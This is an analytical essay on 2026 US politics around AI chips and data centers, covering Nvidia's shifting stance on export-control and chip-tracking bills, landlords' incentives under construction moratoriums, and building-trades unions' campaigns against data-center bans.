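In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the GAIN AI Act. Under the bill, a chipmaker that wanted a license to export advanced AI chips to China, or to other countries under a US arms embargo, would have had to certify that it had given American customers the first chance to buy them, that no American orders were waiting, that the export would not delay later American orders, and that the foreign buyer was not getting better terms. The Senate passed the measure that October as part of its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill.

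Nvidia said the measure would solve "a problem that does not exist," since the company never deprived American customers in order to serve others. If that was true, Nvidia should have been able to provide the certificate easily. But American companies were ordering chips about as fast as Nvidia could deliver them, so orders were always waiting, and a rule against filling foreign orders first might have worked as an export ban.

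During a shortage, a ban on selling chips to China costs a chipmaker little at first, because it can sell every chip at home. Nvidia worried more about later years. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, has long argued that if Chinese companies can't buy American chips, they will build their software around Chinese ones and Nvidia will lose them as customers for good. Without China, Nvidia would also depend more on a few American hyperscalers, some of which hope to replace its chips with their own.

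Those hyperscalers had the opposite interest. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Microsoft publicly supported the measure and that officials at Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff they did too. Google and Meta had not taken a position. Getting chips sooner was the obvious motive, but probably not the only one. That month, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company's problem was a shortage of powered buildings, and that it might end up with chips it couldn't plug in. The measure would also have handicapped Chinese cloud companies, which compete with Amazon and Microsoft in Asia and elsewhere.

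The AI developer Anthropic also supported the bill. It had argued for strict export controls on national-security grounds, and it stood to gain if Chinese developers had fewer chips. Nvidia had earlier accused it of telling "tall tales" about chip smuggling. In November 2025, while the two companies were on opposite sides of the bill, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

Nvidia lobbied with White House backing to strip the measure from the defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Huang met President Trump and Republican senators in early December and said the measure would hurt the United States. The final bill left it out. Days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its best at the time, if the government received 25 percent of the revenue.

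Nvidia lobbied against the measure and got what it wanted, which fits the third and fifth steps of the coalition claim. The case doesn't fit the fourth step, because Nvidia's largest customers and a leading AI developer supported the measure. It is also hard to know how much Nvidia's lobbying mattered. Trump wanted to be free to use chips in his dealings with China, and might have opposed the measure even without Nvidia's lobbying.

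The victory was also worth less than Nvidia had hoped. The company has since stopped selling licensed H200s to China, and its forecast includes no revenue from data-center computing there. Faisal puts Nvidia's sales of less advanced chips in China at $2.4 billion last quarter, about 2 percent of total revenue.

### Nvidia's change of position in 2026

Congress is close to passing stricter rules than the GAIN AI Act. In July 2026 Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defense bill, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports. The act would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in data centers abroad.

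Two other bills are moving with it. The Chip Security Act deals with tracking chips after export. The MATCH Act deals with chipmaking machines and would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron. China's government denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. As of early December, both chambers still had to pass the final defense bill and Trump had to sign it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures will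 very likely become law if they stay in the text.

Nvidia did not repeat its campaign of the year before, at least in public. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the company said it had "confidence in Congress" to decide which chips, and how many, could go to countries of concern. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Banking Committee, Huang said one of his principles was that America should always get the most advanced chips first, which was roughly the purpose of the GAIN AI Act. Banks, who said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill, asked Huang why he was now in favor.

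One reason may be that Nvidia has less to lose. In 2025 it still hoped for large sales in China, but it isn't selling Blackwell chips there now, so a ban on them would take away only possible future sales. Another is that the company is in political trouble. Huang resigned for 11 days in November, as Betz (2026) recounts in *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy*, amid a scandal over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. Lawmakers are investigating whether some of those chips reached China. According to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, Huang told senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, but acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China.

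James Q. Wilson's theory allows for this, since he thought a scandal could get a rule passed despite an industry's objections. It is hard to say what would have happened without the scandal. The AI OVERWATCH Act was in the Senate's bill months before Huang resigned, but the GAIN AI Act had also got that far before failing in the final negotiations. This year those negotiations coincided with the scandal.

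The three bills will probably pass, but that would be only limited evidence that AI can be slowed. In the opening statements in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Scott presented chip controls as a way to win a race against China and said "sitting this race out is not an option." Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also supports all three bills, but she wants to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence." Both can support export controls because the controls slow only China. Scott would probably not support a training limit on American companies.

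### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling. An export license controls where a chip goes first, but a buyer in Malaysia, for example, can resell it or ship it elsewhere. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to check where advanced AI chips are after they leave the United States.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to check a chip's location. Inspectors could visit the data center, the company could attest that the chips are still there, or the chip could respond to signals that reveal roughly where it is. The bill would not require chips to report what they are computing.

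Signals can establish a location because nothing travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so

*greatest possible distance = 200 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2*

If the chip's answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singapore server that quickly cannot be in Shanghai. A smuggler can add delay to make the chip look farther away, but can't shorten the signal's travel time. The method fails if somebody copies the secret key out of the chip, and it doesn't give the chip's exact location.

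Nvidia objected on security grounds, with its chief security officer, David Reber, arguing in August 2025 that building backdoors or remote "kill switches" into chips would be a gift to hackers. That objection is fair for a kill switch but much weaker for a location check. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to worry, because Chinese customers would be less willing to buy chips that might send information to the US government. China's internet regulator had just summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips had backdoors, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking.

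The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that the reaction from Nvidia's representatives in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster wants the bill to pass, and he said the representatives never put anything in writing. His account is still easy to believe, because Nvidia had by then been offering customers its own location software, Fleet Intelligence, for about a year.

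On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it was expanding its export-compliance program. It will now require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence software. Stanciuc reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-center chips and that its records are used in Commerce Department audits. Those 100,000 chips are a small share of what Nvidia has sold. Assuming a round figure of $50,000 for a chip and the equipment sold with it, Nvidia's data-center revenue last quarter alone would equal more than 2 million chips.

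The version of the bill now attached to the defense package seems fairly mild. According to Faisal, the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so exporters may be able to comply without adding anything to the chip. Nvidia, which already has its own software, might find such a rule easier to meet than smaller rivals.

### Why tracking matters for a training limit

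Anybody who wanted to enforce a training limit would need to know where large numbers of AI chips are. Proposals for such limits often set a maximum amount of computing, and the number of chips at a site determines how much it can do:

*computing = chips × speed × share of speed actually used × time*

A site with 100,000 chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, running at 40 percent of that speed, would perform about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A site with 1,000 of the same chips would need about eight years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. With a reliable register of chips, inspectors could therefore ignore small sites and focus on the few large enough to break the limit.

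The Chip Security Act would provide only part of this. It covers exported chips, and many of the largest training sites are in the United States. A location check cannot show whether chips are being used for training or inference, and a company could split a training run among several smaller sites. Inspectors would still need access to a site or its records to find out what the chips were doing. Older chips may lack the necessary features, although software like Fleet Intelligence can cover some chips Nvidia has already sold.

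Even so, the Act would make a later limit on training easier to enforce, since regulators and chipmakers would already have tested the tracking methods, and a new law could extend them to chips used domestically. So a chipmaker that feared such a limit would have a reason to fight tracking now. But Nvidia's public arguments were about hackers and customers' trust, and it has since adopted tracking for some customers to address Congress's concerns about smuggling. Concern about China may produce tools for enforcing a training limit, even though many of the Act's supporters don't want one.

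### Limits on sales divide the supply chain

Chipmakers want as many buyers as possible, and buyers want chips to be plentiful and cheap. A rule that removes Chinese buyers hurts Nvidia but can help Microsoft. Some AI developers also want export limits, because they hold back Chinese competitors. These companies' interests are much closer when the limits are on construction, since Nvidia loses orders, cloud companies lose capacity to rent out, and developers have less computing to use.

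The details of a chip rule can also change which companies support it. Cloud companies that liked the GAIN AI Act may not like the AI OVERWATCH Act's limits on remote access, because they could lose Chinese customers at their own data centers abroad. Under the MATCH Act, ASML would lose sales in China, which it expects to supply about 20 percent of its revenue this year. American makers of chip-making tools already face stricter US controls, so they may gain if their foreign rivals have to follow similar ones. Negotiators have softened that bill so that ASML could still service restricted machines in China with US permission, rather than being banned outright from doing so.

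A long construction moratorium in the United States could widen the split between Nvidia and its American customers. If hyperscalers had nowhere to put more chips, they would order fewer and care less about being first in line. Nvidia would then need foreign buyers more, which would give it a stronger reason to fight export controls.

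## Data-center landlords and the value of scarcity

Owners of finished data centers could make money from a construction moratorium. If nobody can build new space, tenants compete for existing space and rents rise. Most large landlords are also developers, though, and a moratorium would stop their next projects.

### Who owns the buildings

Hyperscalers own many of their data centers and rent others. Two of the largest landlords, Digital Realty and Equinix, are real estate investment trusts, which largely avoid corporate income tax if they pay at least 90 percent of their taxable income to shareholders. Digital Realty has more than 300 data centers and rents space to customers of all sizes, including hyperscalers that rent whole buildings. Equinix mostly rents smaller spaces to businesses that want to connect to each other's networks. Private-equity firms own other large landlords, such as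 QTS, which Blackstone bought for about $10 billion in 2021.

Developers find land, arrange power and permits, and lease or sell the result. EdgeConneX, for example, is developing a data center worth nearly $2 billion for Microsoft on 136 acres in Union City, Georgia (Hansen, 2026, *Georgia data centers fill up as soon as they're built*). Newcomers are joining the established developers. *The Rise of Data Center Wildcatters* (Pascus, 2026) compares the newcomers to speculative oil drillers. Youngwoo & Associates, a New York firm that once hoped to turn a Bronx armory into a market, now develops only data centers (Engquist, 2026, *The Daily Dirt*).

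Farmers and other landowners can make a lot of money by selling to developers. In its first-quarter results, Digital Realty (2026) reported paying $50 million for 30 acres near Portland, or about $1.7 million an acre, compared with an average of roughly $6,000 an acre for American cropland. The Portland site should support 160 megawatts of computing, so the land cost about $310,000 per megawatt, a small fraction of the roughly $14 million per megawatt that Digital Realty spends on a project. Developers often buy an option first, paying a small sum for the right to buy the land later. The landowner can lose nearly the whole sale price if a moratorium arrives before the developer uses the option, but loses nothing if it arrives after the sale.

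### How a large lease works

Landlords charge for power capacity rather than floor space. In its second-quarter results, Digital Realty (2026) reported an average rent of $157 per kilowatt per month on new leases above one megawatt, and $280 on smaller ones. At $157, a tenant with 100 megawatts pays

100,000 kW × $157 × 12 = $188 million a year.

Large leases usually run for 10 to 15 years, with small annual rent increases. The tenant pays for the electricity it uses, so the landlord carries little risk from power prices. The rent is the same whether the chips run or sit idle, as with a utility's minimum-bill contract.

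A tenant that leaves early normally owes the remaining rent unless the lease allows early termination. The tenant takes its chips, and the landlord keeps the building, the cooling equipment and usually the power connection. In a tight market, the landlord may quickly find a new tenant who will pay more.

Tenants can get out of a lease more easily before the building is ready. In early 2025, analysts at the bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had canceled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts, citing delays to buildings and power. If a moratorium delays a project, the developer could therefore lose its tenant as well as a year of rent, depending on how the lease treats government-caused delays.

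A long lease also protects a landlord only if the tenant can keep paying rent. On its July earnings call, Digital Realty (2026) told analysts that its largest leases go to established hyperscalers with strong credit ratings, and that it had made no sizable commitments to riskier AI companies.

### Why a moratorium can raise the value of finished space

Suppose one company owns the 100-megawatt building in the example above, and another owns a field nearby with a power agreement and plans for a similar building. The county then stops issuing permits for two years. The second company earns nothing but still pays interest on the land and perhaps deposits to the utility. The first company collects the same rent until its tenant's lease expires. If market rents have risen 20 percent by then, it collects an extra $38 million a year without spending much. A buyer who accepts a 6 percent return would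 pay about $630 million more for the building.

Finished space is already very scarce. Landlords in the main US markets had 10.9 gigawatts of capacity in the first half of 2026, and only 1.4 percent of it was vacant, according to *CBRE* (Vincent, 2026), an article on figures from the property-services firm CBRE. The vacant capacity was about 150 megawatts, less than the 200 megawatts Digital Realty leased in a single Charlotte deal this year. *North American data center vacancy holds at just 1%* (Patrizio, 2026) gives a similar figure for the continent. Atlanta had 1 percent vacancy at the end of March despite record construction.

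Tenants are paying higher rents because data-center space is scarce. When customers renewed their leases in the second quarter, Digital Realty raised their rents by more than 25 percent on average, a company record. The average increase was 5.2 percent on leases up to one megawatt and 66.7 percent on larger ones. One large tenant had the right to renew at a fixed rate, but it wanted a longer term than its contract offered, which let Digital Realty renegotiate the rent at market prices.

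The largest increases came from Singapore, where the government stopped approving new data centers in 2019, resumed in 2022 and has rationed permission since. Singapore is also short of land and power, and the increases came from only a few leases, so the moratorium can't explain all of the rise. Still, the increases suggest how much an owner can gain when tenants need to be in a particular place and almost nobody can build there.

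Resale prices are high too. In June 2026 Digital Realty bought Blackstone's 64 percent share of three data centers in Northern Virginia for about $3.5 billion in cash and shares. Including debt, the price works out to roughly $21 million per megawatt, even though the buildings still needed some work. That is about 50 percent more than Digital Realty's average construction cost. Tenants had already leased all the space, and developers hope to sell for more than they spent, so scarcity probably explains only part of the gap.

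Data-center executives know that local opposition may let them charge higher rents. On Digital Realty's July call, an analyst asked whether political activity in New York State and in Loudoun County and Manassas, Virginia, might raise rents in those places. Andrew Power, the chief executive, agreed that building was getting harder, which he said made the company's existing data centers "even more precious and valuable" to customers. He did not go as far as welcoming moratoriums, and said the company was trying to show communities what it contributes.

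In VectorShift's transcript of Equinix's July call, chief executive Adaire Fox-Martin said, without mentioning moratoriums, that she expected to raise existing customers' rents toward market rates, particularly in Frankfurt, Amsterdam and Ashburn, Virginia, where new capacity is hard to add. By October, Equinix (2026) was reporting "strengthening pricing" and record new bookings of $533 million a year, up 35 percent.

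American moratoriums have probably contributed little to these results so far. Demand has grown enormously, and power was scarce before many communities objected. However, Vincent reports that local approvals now constrain new sites, along with power and fiber connections. The Bipartisan Policy Center had counted 54 local moratoriums by late July 2026, according to Duane Morris' *Local governments push back against data center development* (2026), but many of those places may never have attracted a large data center. A local ban also does little to raise rents if tenants can easily go to the next county.

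### What landlords say and do

The Data Center Coalition, a trade group that includes the landlords Digital Realty and Equinix, opposes moratoriums, and no large landlord appears to have supported one. Engquist reports that developers blame "misinformation" for the bans. Robert Montejo, a lawyer at Duane Morris who represents developers, said that data centers will be built and that the question was how to build them responsibly.

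The two trusts talk more about their own good behavior than about the faults of a ban. Power told investors that Digital Realty's data centers use less water than 18 California golf courses. Equinix published community principles that include paying directly for the energy and grid infrastructure it needs. Equinix (2026) also announced that it had signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Both companies seem willing to accept conditions on construction if that keeps it legal.

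The landlords' planned projects help explain this conduct, which would look odd if they cared mainly about rent from finished buildings. Digital Realty operates just over 3 gigawatts and has room to add about 9 gigawatts, including 1.4 gigawatts under construction. Equinix controls land for 3 gigawatts, has about 700 megawatts of that under construction, and plans to spend $5–7 billion a year through 2029.

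Digital Realty's recent leases allow a rough comparison of its gains from scarcity and from growth. The record rent increases on second-quarter renewals were worth roughly $50 million a year. In July it signed two leases for new hyperscale space, and its share of the rent is $205 million a year. The new space costs far more to provide, since a renewal needs almost no spending. But Digital Realty expects its projects to earn 11.5 percent a year on their cost, so if financing costs 6 percent, it would keep about half of the new rent, or $100 million. The two leases would therefore earn it about twice as much as the quarter's rent increases.

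Rent increases also arrive slowly, because only a small part of the large leases expires each year. A long moratorium would eventually raise rents on most of the portfolio, so this comparison would look different after a decade, but shareholders expect growth sooner. *Digital Realty’s AI-fueled pipeline points to double-digit FFO growth* (Sarfare, Shetty and Parihar, 2026) reports that analysts expect the company's main measure of earnings per share to rise from $7.39 in 2025 to $10.15 in 2028, or about 11 percent a year. New buildings have to supply much of that growth. SmartArena's *Digital Realty v treťom štvrťroku 2026 zvýšil Core FFO na 2,10 USD* (2026) reports that the company signed new leases worth a record $855 million a year in rent in the third quarter of 2026.

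Landlords also have reason to fear that a temporary ban will last or spread. Getlen (2026), in *New York's Temporary Data Center Moratorium May Mean Permanent Losses*, argues that a 12-month delay can feel like "a financial eternity" in a business with long construction schedules. Developers may move their money to another state and stay there. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted by Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, said that "the real worry in the industry isn't New York specifically, it is the precedent." A landlord might profit from a ban in one city, but if bans spread to most of the places where it owns land, it would have to write off much of that land's value.

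New rules could also apply to finished buildings. *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* (Burns, 2026) describes a bill, on hold during New York's moratorium, that would require large data centers to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030. The bill might also affect existing sites with water-intensive cooling. An owner who welcomed a moratorium in the hope of higher rents could find that the same politicians wanted to regulate its existing buildings next.

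Hyperscalers want more space and lower rents, so a landlord that lobbied for a shortage would anger the few customers who sign its largest leases.

These explanations apply less well to an owner with finished buildings and no plans to build, such as a pension fund that bought one data center for its rent. Such an owner has little reason to fight a local moratorium and could benefit by keeping quiet. That would be hard to observe, because nobody has to announce a decision not to lobby. Developers with no finished buildings have the opposite incentive. A trust can move its money to another region, as Digital Realty is doing with a new campus near Kansas City, but a small developer with one blocked site may lose everything it has spent. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that halted projects of all kinds accounted for an estimated $64 billion of planned investment in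 the third quarter of 2026.

### What a training limit would do to rents

A limit on training frontier models would affect landlords differently, because it would reduce one source of demand without restricting the supply of buildings.

A landlord whose tenants mostly run inference would lose nothing at first, because the tenants would still need their computers and still owe rent. Digital Realty is probably close to this case, since its large tenants also use its space for ordinary cloud computing. Its technology chief, Chris Sharp, said on the July call that inference had overtaken training in 2026, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. But he was describing the industry, and the company doesn't say how its tenants divide their space between training and inference.

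The risk to this landlord would come later. If AI companies could no longer use their largest sites for frontier training, they might move inference there and rent less space elsewhere. A single 500-megawatt campus has more than three times the capacity of all the vacant space in the main US markets. If several campuses became available at once, landlords could lose much of their power to raise rents, unless demand for inference grew fast enough to fill those campuses.

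An owner whose campus was built for training has more to lose. BTW Media's *Digital Realty's AI power arbitrage* points out that training clusters need large blocks of space in one place, while inference can be more spread out and may need to be closer to users. Suppose a developer leases a 500-megawatt campus to an AI company for 15 years at $157 per kilowatt per month. If a training limit takes effect after five years, the tenant still owes about $9.4 billion. A hyperscaler could pay that and find another use for the campus. An AI company that had counted on selling ever more capable models might go bankrupt, leaving the developer to find another tenant for a very large site.

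Such a campus could still be useful for inference. A signal takes about 40 milliseconds to cross the United States and back through optical fiber, although real routes are longer. A chatbot often needs several seconds to finish an answer, so distance rules out fewer uses than landlords' marketing of well-connected sites might suggest. The owner's main problem would be the site's size, since few tenants need 500 megawatts, and those that do might have spare training campuses of their own.

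## Construction unions and the fight over moratoriums

The building trades (electricians, pipefitters, ironworkers, laborers and others) have a purer interest in new construction than any other group in the supposed coalition, because their pay stops when the building is finished. In *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* (Plautz, 2026), Jason Shedlock, head of Maine's building trades council, calls the construction industry "a string of temporary jobs."

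Between jobs, union members usually sign an out-of-work list and wait for a contractor to ask the union for workers. In March 2026, UA Local 290, the Oregon State Association of Electrical Workers and IBEW Local 48 (2026) told Oregon legislators that members were already leaving the state to find work. The unions were opposing an amendment that they expected to discourage data centers. They also said that finished data centers need maintenance and refurbishment. That work gives the trades some interest in existing capacity, but maintaining a data center takes far fewer people than building one.

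Suppose a union local has 1,200 members working on data centers, each project takes two years, and the completion dates are evenly spread. If the state stops issuing permits, work continues at the sites that already have them, but about 50 members a month finish with no new data center to go to. After a year, 600 have run out of data-center work. Some will find other jobs, perhaps at lower pay or in another state. Lifting the moratorium doesn't help the rest right away, because developers still have to get permits and hire contractors.

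### How much construction work data centers provide

Spending on data-center construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, up 93.9 percent from a year earlier, according to Census Bureau data in Peck (2026), *Data center boom stays red-hot*. The St. Louis Fed's *Total Construction Spending* (2026) gives an annual rate of $2,216 billion for all American construction that month, so data centers accounted for about 4.7 percent of the total.

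Two figures from the spring of 2026 differ by a factor of 13. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) put data centers at 2.3 percent of US construction spending, while Plautz put them at nearly 30 percent of the value of all construction. The first figure is consistent with Census Bureau data at the time, which showed an annual rate of $50 billion in April. The bureau has probably revised that number upward since, so the share may not have doubled in six months. The second figure can't be right as stated, because 30 percent of all construction would be about $650 billion a year, six times the October rate.

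The 30 percent probably refers to a narrower category and a different way of counting. ConstructConnect's *How the Construction Industry is Performing without Data Center Starts* reports that offices, where data centers make up nearly 90 percent of the spending, accounted for 25 percent of nonresidential building starts in 2025. Nonresidential building excludes homes, roads and power plants. Starts also count a project's whole value when it breaks ground, while the Census Bureau counts work as builders do it, so starts rise much faster in a boom. Guckes and Bell (2026), in *May 2026 Data Center Report*, found $46.5 billion of data-center starts in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $7.3 billion a year earlier. At that pace, data centers could well have reached nearly 30 percent of nonresidential building starts by March.

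Axios (2026) reports that the census figure covers only the buildings, or "shells," which make up roughly 20 percent of a data center's full cost, and leaves out the servers and chips. The building cost is the more useful number for the trades because their pay comes from it. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) writes in its post *'Essential to the Future of AI'* (2026) that electrical subcontractors receive 45 to 70 percent of the construction cost of a typical data center. At the October rate, that would be $47–74 billion a year, which has to cover materials as well as wages.

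A national share of 4.7 percent also understates how much some unions rely on data centers. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) reports estimates from local officials that data centers provide at least 40 percent of the hours worked by building trades members around Columbus, Ohio, and at least half for the IBEW local in Washington, D.C. After recruiting no apprentices for four years, Boilermakers Local 154 in Pennsylvania now has a class of more than 200 because data centers need power plants. Other work has become scarcer. Contractor's *Nonresidential Construction Spending Shows Mixed Trends Amid Data Center Boom* reports that private nonresidential spending outside data centers fell 7.9 percent in the year to June 2026.

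Most construction workers are not in a union. The Bureau of Labor Statistics page *Construction* puts membership at 11.1 percent in 2025. The share on data centers is higher, but nobody knows the exact figure. A contractors' association told Levy that it was probably about a third, as in commercial construction generally, and Google said that union members do most of the work on its sites. The United Association (UA), the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, says it has members on more than 90 percent of data-center projects, but that would include a project with a few UA pipefitters and no other union workers.

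### What the unions did in 2026

In May 2026 the IBEW sent a memo to its roughly 900,000 members, asking them to lobby Congress against any bill that would ban data-center construction. The union gave them an online toolkit for contacting their representatives and sent politicians a list of principles. Erica Fein, the union's legislative director, said the list drew "the most responses we have ever had from the Hill."

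The UA responded more bluntly when Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, spoke in favor of a national moratorium. The union's president, McManus (2026), accused him in a letter of "pandering to extreme activists and special interests" and mentioned that the union had more than 1,000 members in his district. Some unions have gone further and threatened to withhold campaign support from politicians who oppose data centers, according to Business Report's *Data centers face backlash, but unions are fighting for the jobs*, which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* article.

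Union members have also filled seats at local meetings, where they are sometimes the only people who speak for a project. In Hobart, Indiana, the president of an ironworkers' local thanked the city council for "being the adults in the room" on an Amazon data center. In Joliet, Illinois, members sat in the front row with signs reading "vote yes for union jobs," and one resident complained that they had bullied people on the way in. A neighbor worried about noise may take an electrician from the next town more seriously than an executive, but not if the electrician seems to be there to intimidate people.

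Developers get this support along with the labor. Mike Monroe, chief of staff at the federation North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), told Bloomberg Law that its "value proposition" includes how it engages the community as well as the quality of its members' work. Technology companies have been seeking closer ties with the unions. OpenAI announced a collaboration with NABTU on labor standards and apprenticeships in March 2026, and Microsoft expanded a partnership on AI training in April. Google gave $10 million to a union-backed program for electricians. *Meta partners with North America's Building Trades Unions* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a similar training program that Meta announced in August. The companies would have reason to do this even if they had no opponents, since they say they need hundreds of thousands more skilled workers.

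In September the two sides formed an openly political group, the American Infrastructure Alliance. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) lists its backers as OpenAI, the investor SoftBank, the landlord QTS and its owner Blackstone, along with the IBEW, the UA and the unions of sheet-metal workers, ironworkers and insulators. The alliance plans campaigns in seven states, including Texas and Pennsylvania. It offers to help officials write standards for data centers in 2027 and hopes they will drop moratoriums in return.

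This is strong evidence for the fourth step of the coalition claim, that the groups act together and with the AI companies. But Nichols doesn't name the hyperscalers or utilities among the backers, so the alliance is much smaller than the coalition the claim describes. The offer is also a concession. The group's polling in Ohio found that 67 percent of people had an unfavorable opinion of data centers and 18 percent a favorable one, and that those figures reversed if data centers promised low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue.

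McManus has played down the unions' influence. He told Levy that if his union chose to have a moratorium, "the data centers would still be getting built." That is true of a boycott, because nonunion contractors would take the work, but a legal moratorium would stop those contractors too. Although unions can't halt construction themselves, they may be able to stop legislators from halting or regulating it.

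### Colorado and Illinois

In 2026, Colorado state senator Cathy Kipp, a Democrat, sponsored a bill that would have imposed clean-energy requirements and other restrictions on data centers. She knew it couldn't pass without labor's support, so she added tax breaks for some projects. "We worked our butts off to give them what they said they wanted," she told Plautz.

The unions stayed opposed. They spoke mainly through Climate Jobs Colorado, a coalition of labor groups that supports environmental policies and includes the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions. The coalition argued that the bill would make Colorado the hardest state to build in. Its director, Nate Bernstein, said developers might go to neighboring states such as Wyoming and burn fossil fuels there, so Colorado would lose the jobs without reducing emissions. Kipp withdrew the bill days before the session ended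 in May but has already filed it for next year. She and Bernstein both say they want to negotiate.

Kipp's bill would have set conditions on construction without banning it. The trades, then, sometimes oppose conditions as well as bans if they think the conditions will drive projects away. Tax breaks may also have been a poor offer to a union, because they go to the developer and help an electrician only if they bring in a project that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

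Early in 2026, Illinois legislators considered a bill setting standards for data centers, including a requirement that they supply their own energy. Unions fought the bill, and it failed to advance. Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, also wanted to pause state tax incentives for new data centers for two years. Environmental groups supported the pause and pushed harder for it after the bill stalled. Local 150 of the International Union of Operating Engineers, whose members run cranes and bulldozers in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa, opposed the pause.

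Business groups complicated the argument by warning that the state's biometric privacy law could also send investment to Indiana or Wisconsin. The law lets people sue companies that collect face scans or voiceprints without permission, and Meta had paid $650 million to settle one such case. Legislators left the incentive pause out of the budget they took up on May 31, an hour before their deadline, but could return to it at the end of the year.

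The evidence that unions made the difference is stronger in Colorado than in Illinois. Kipp, who was in a position to know, said she needed labor's support and couldn't get it. In Illinois, business groups also objected, and a governor's proposal can drop out of a last-minute budget for many reasons. Plautz says only that union opposition "helped sink" regulatory bills there and in Pennsylvania. Still, Colorado and Illinois both have Democratic governors and legislatures, with whom unions have more influence than technology companies do. Unions have also defended Virginia's sales tax exemption, and in Maine they withdrew their support from a bill to study data-center restrictions once legislators added a temporary ban, which the governor later vetoed.

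### The split in organized labor

Other unions see AI mainly as a threat to their members' jobs. These members, who include nurses, teachers and flight attendants, gain nothing from data-center construction. In April 2026 about half a dozen union leaders stood beside Senator Bernie Sanders as he called for a national moratorium, but only two explicitly supported a slowdown.

National Nurses United has endorsed the moratorium. Its co-president Jamie Brown said hospitals were using untested AI to justify unsafe staffing and replace nurses' judgment. Sara Nelson, president of the Association of Flight Attendants, said "we got to slow down and have some regulation in place," but her union has not endorsed the bill. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, attended too and later said her union wanted "protections and safeguards" rather than a moratorium. But one of the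 union's affiliates, the American Association of University Professors, backs the moratorium and rejects what it calls a false choice between good union jobs and democratic oversight of technology.

This puts the AFL-CIO, with 65 unions and nearly 15 million workers, in a difficult position. Its June 2026 convention adopted a resolution demanding that data centers be built by union members and that technology companies pay for the energy and water they use. It also asked for protections against AI in the workplace, including openness about its use in hiring, but Nelson said the resolution fell short.

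The building trades gained more from the compromise than the unions that wanted a slowdown. The resolution accepts that data centers will continue to be built, and Weingarten said her federation was deferring to the AFL-CIO on the issue. Olson's theory of collective action helps explain this outcome. A moratorium would put specific electricians out of work within months, while any protection it gave a teacher or a nurse would be uncertain and years away, because AI companies could keep improving and selling their models with the data centers they already have.

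Some labor organizers think the trades are misjudging their own interests. In Portside's *It’s Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), Stephen Lerner, who helped organize more than 100,000 janitors in the 1980s and 1990s, points out that unions represented 80 percent of construction workers at the end of the Second World War. He argues that very large projects contributed to the decline since then. When union members all went to build the Washington Metro in the 1970s and 1980s, nonunion contractors took over the ordinary work they had left and kept it.

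Lerner's warning is plausible, and especially serious for locals that get half their hours from data centers. But to heed it, members would have to give up well-paid work now for a stronger union later, at a time when other private construction is shrinking. The unionized share of construction also rose from 10.3 to 11.1 percent in 2025, according to BLS figures. One year's change says little about what will happen when the boom ends, but it makes his case less persuasive to members who are earning full paychecks.

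### What the trades want instead of a moratorium

The trades' main demands concern who does the work and on what terms. According to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, the IBEW mainly wants labor agreements, registered apprenticeships and bidding rules that favor contractors who treat workers well. Many bills also require a *prevailing wage*, the pay and benefits that most workers in an occupation receive in a given area. Under a *project labor agreement*, contractors and unions settle wages and working rules before anyone is hired, and the unions normally promise not to strike.

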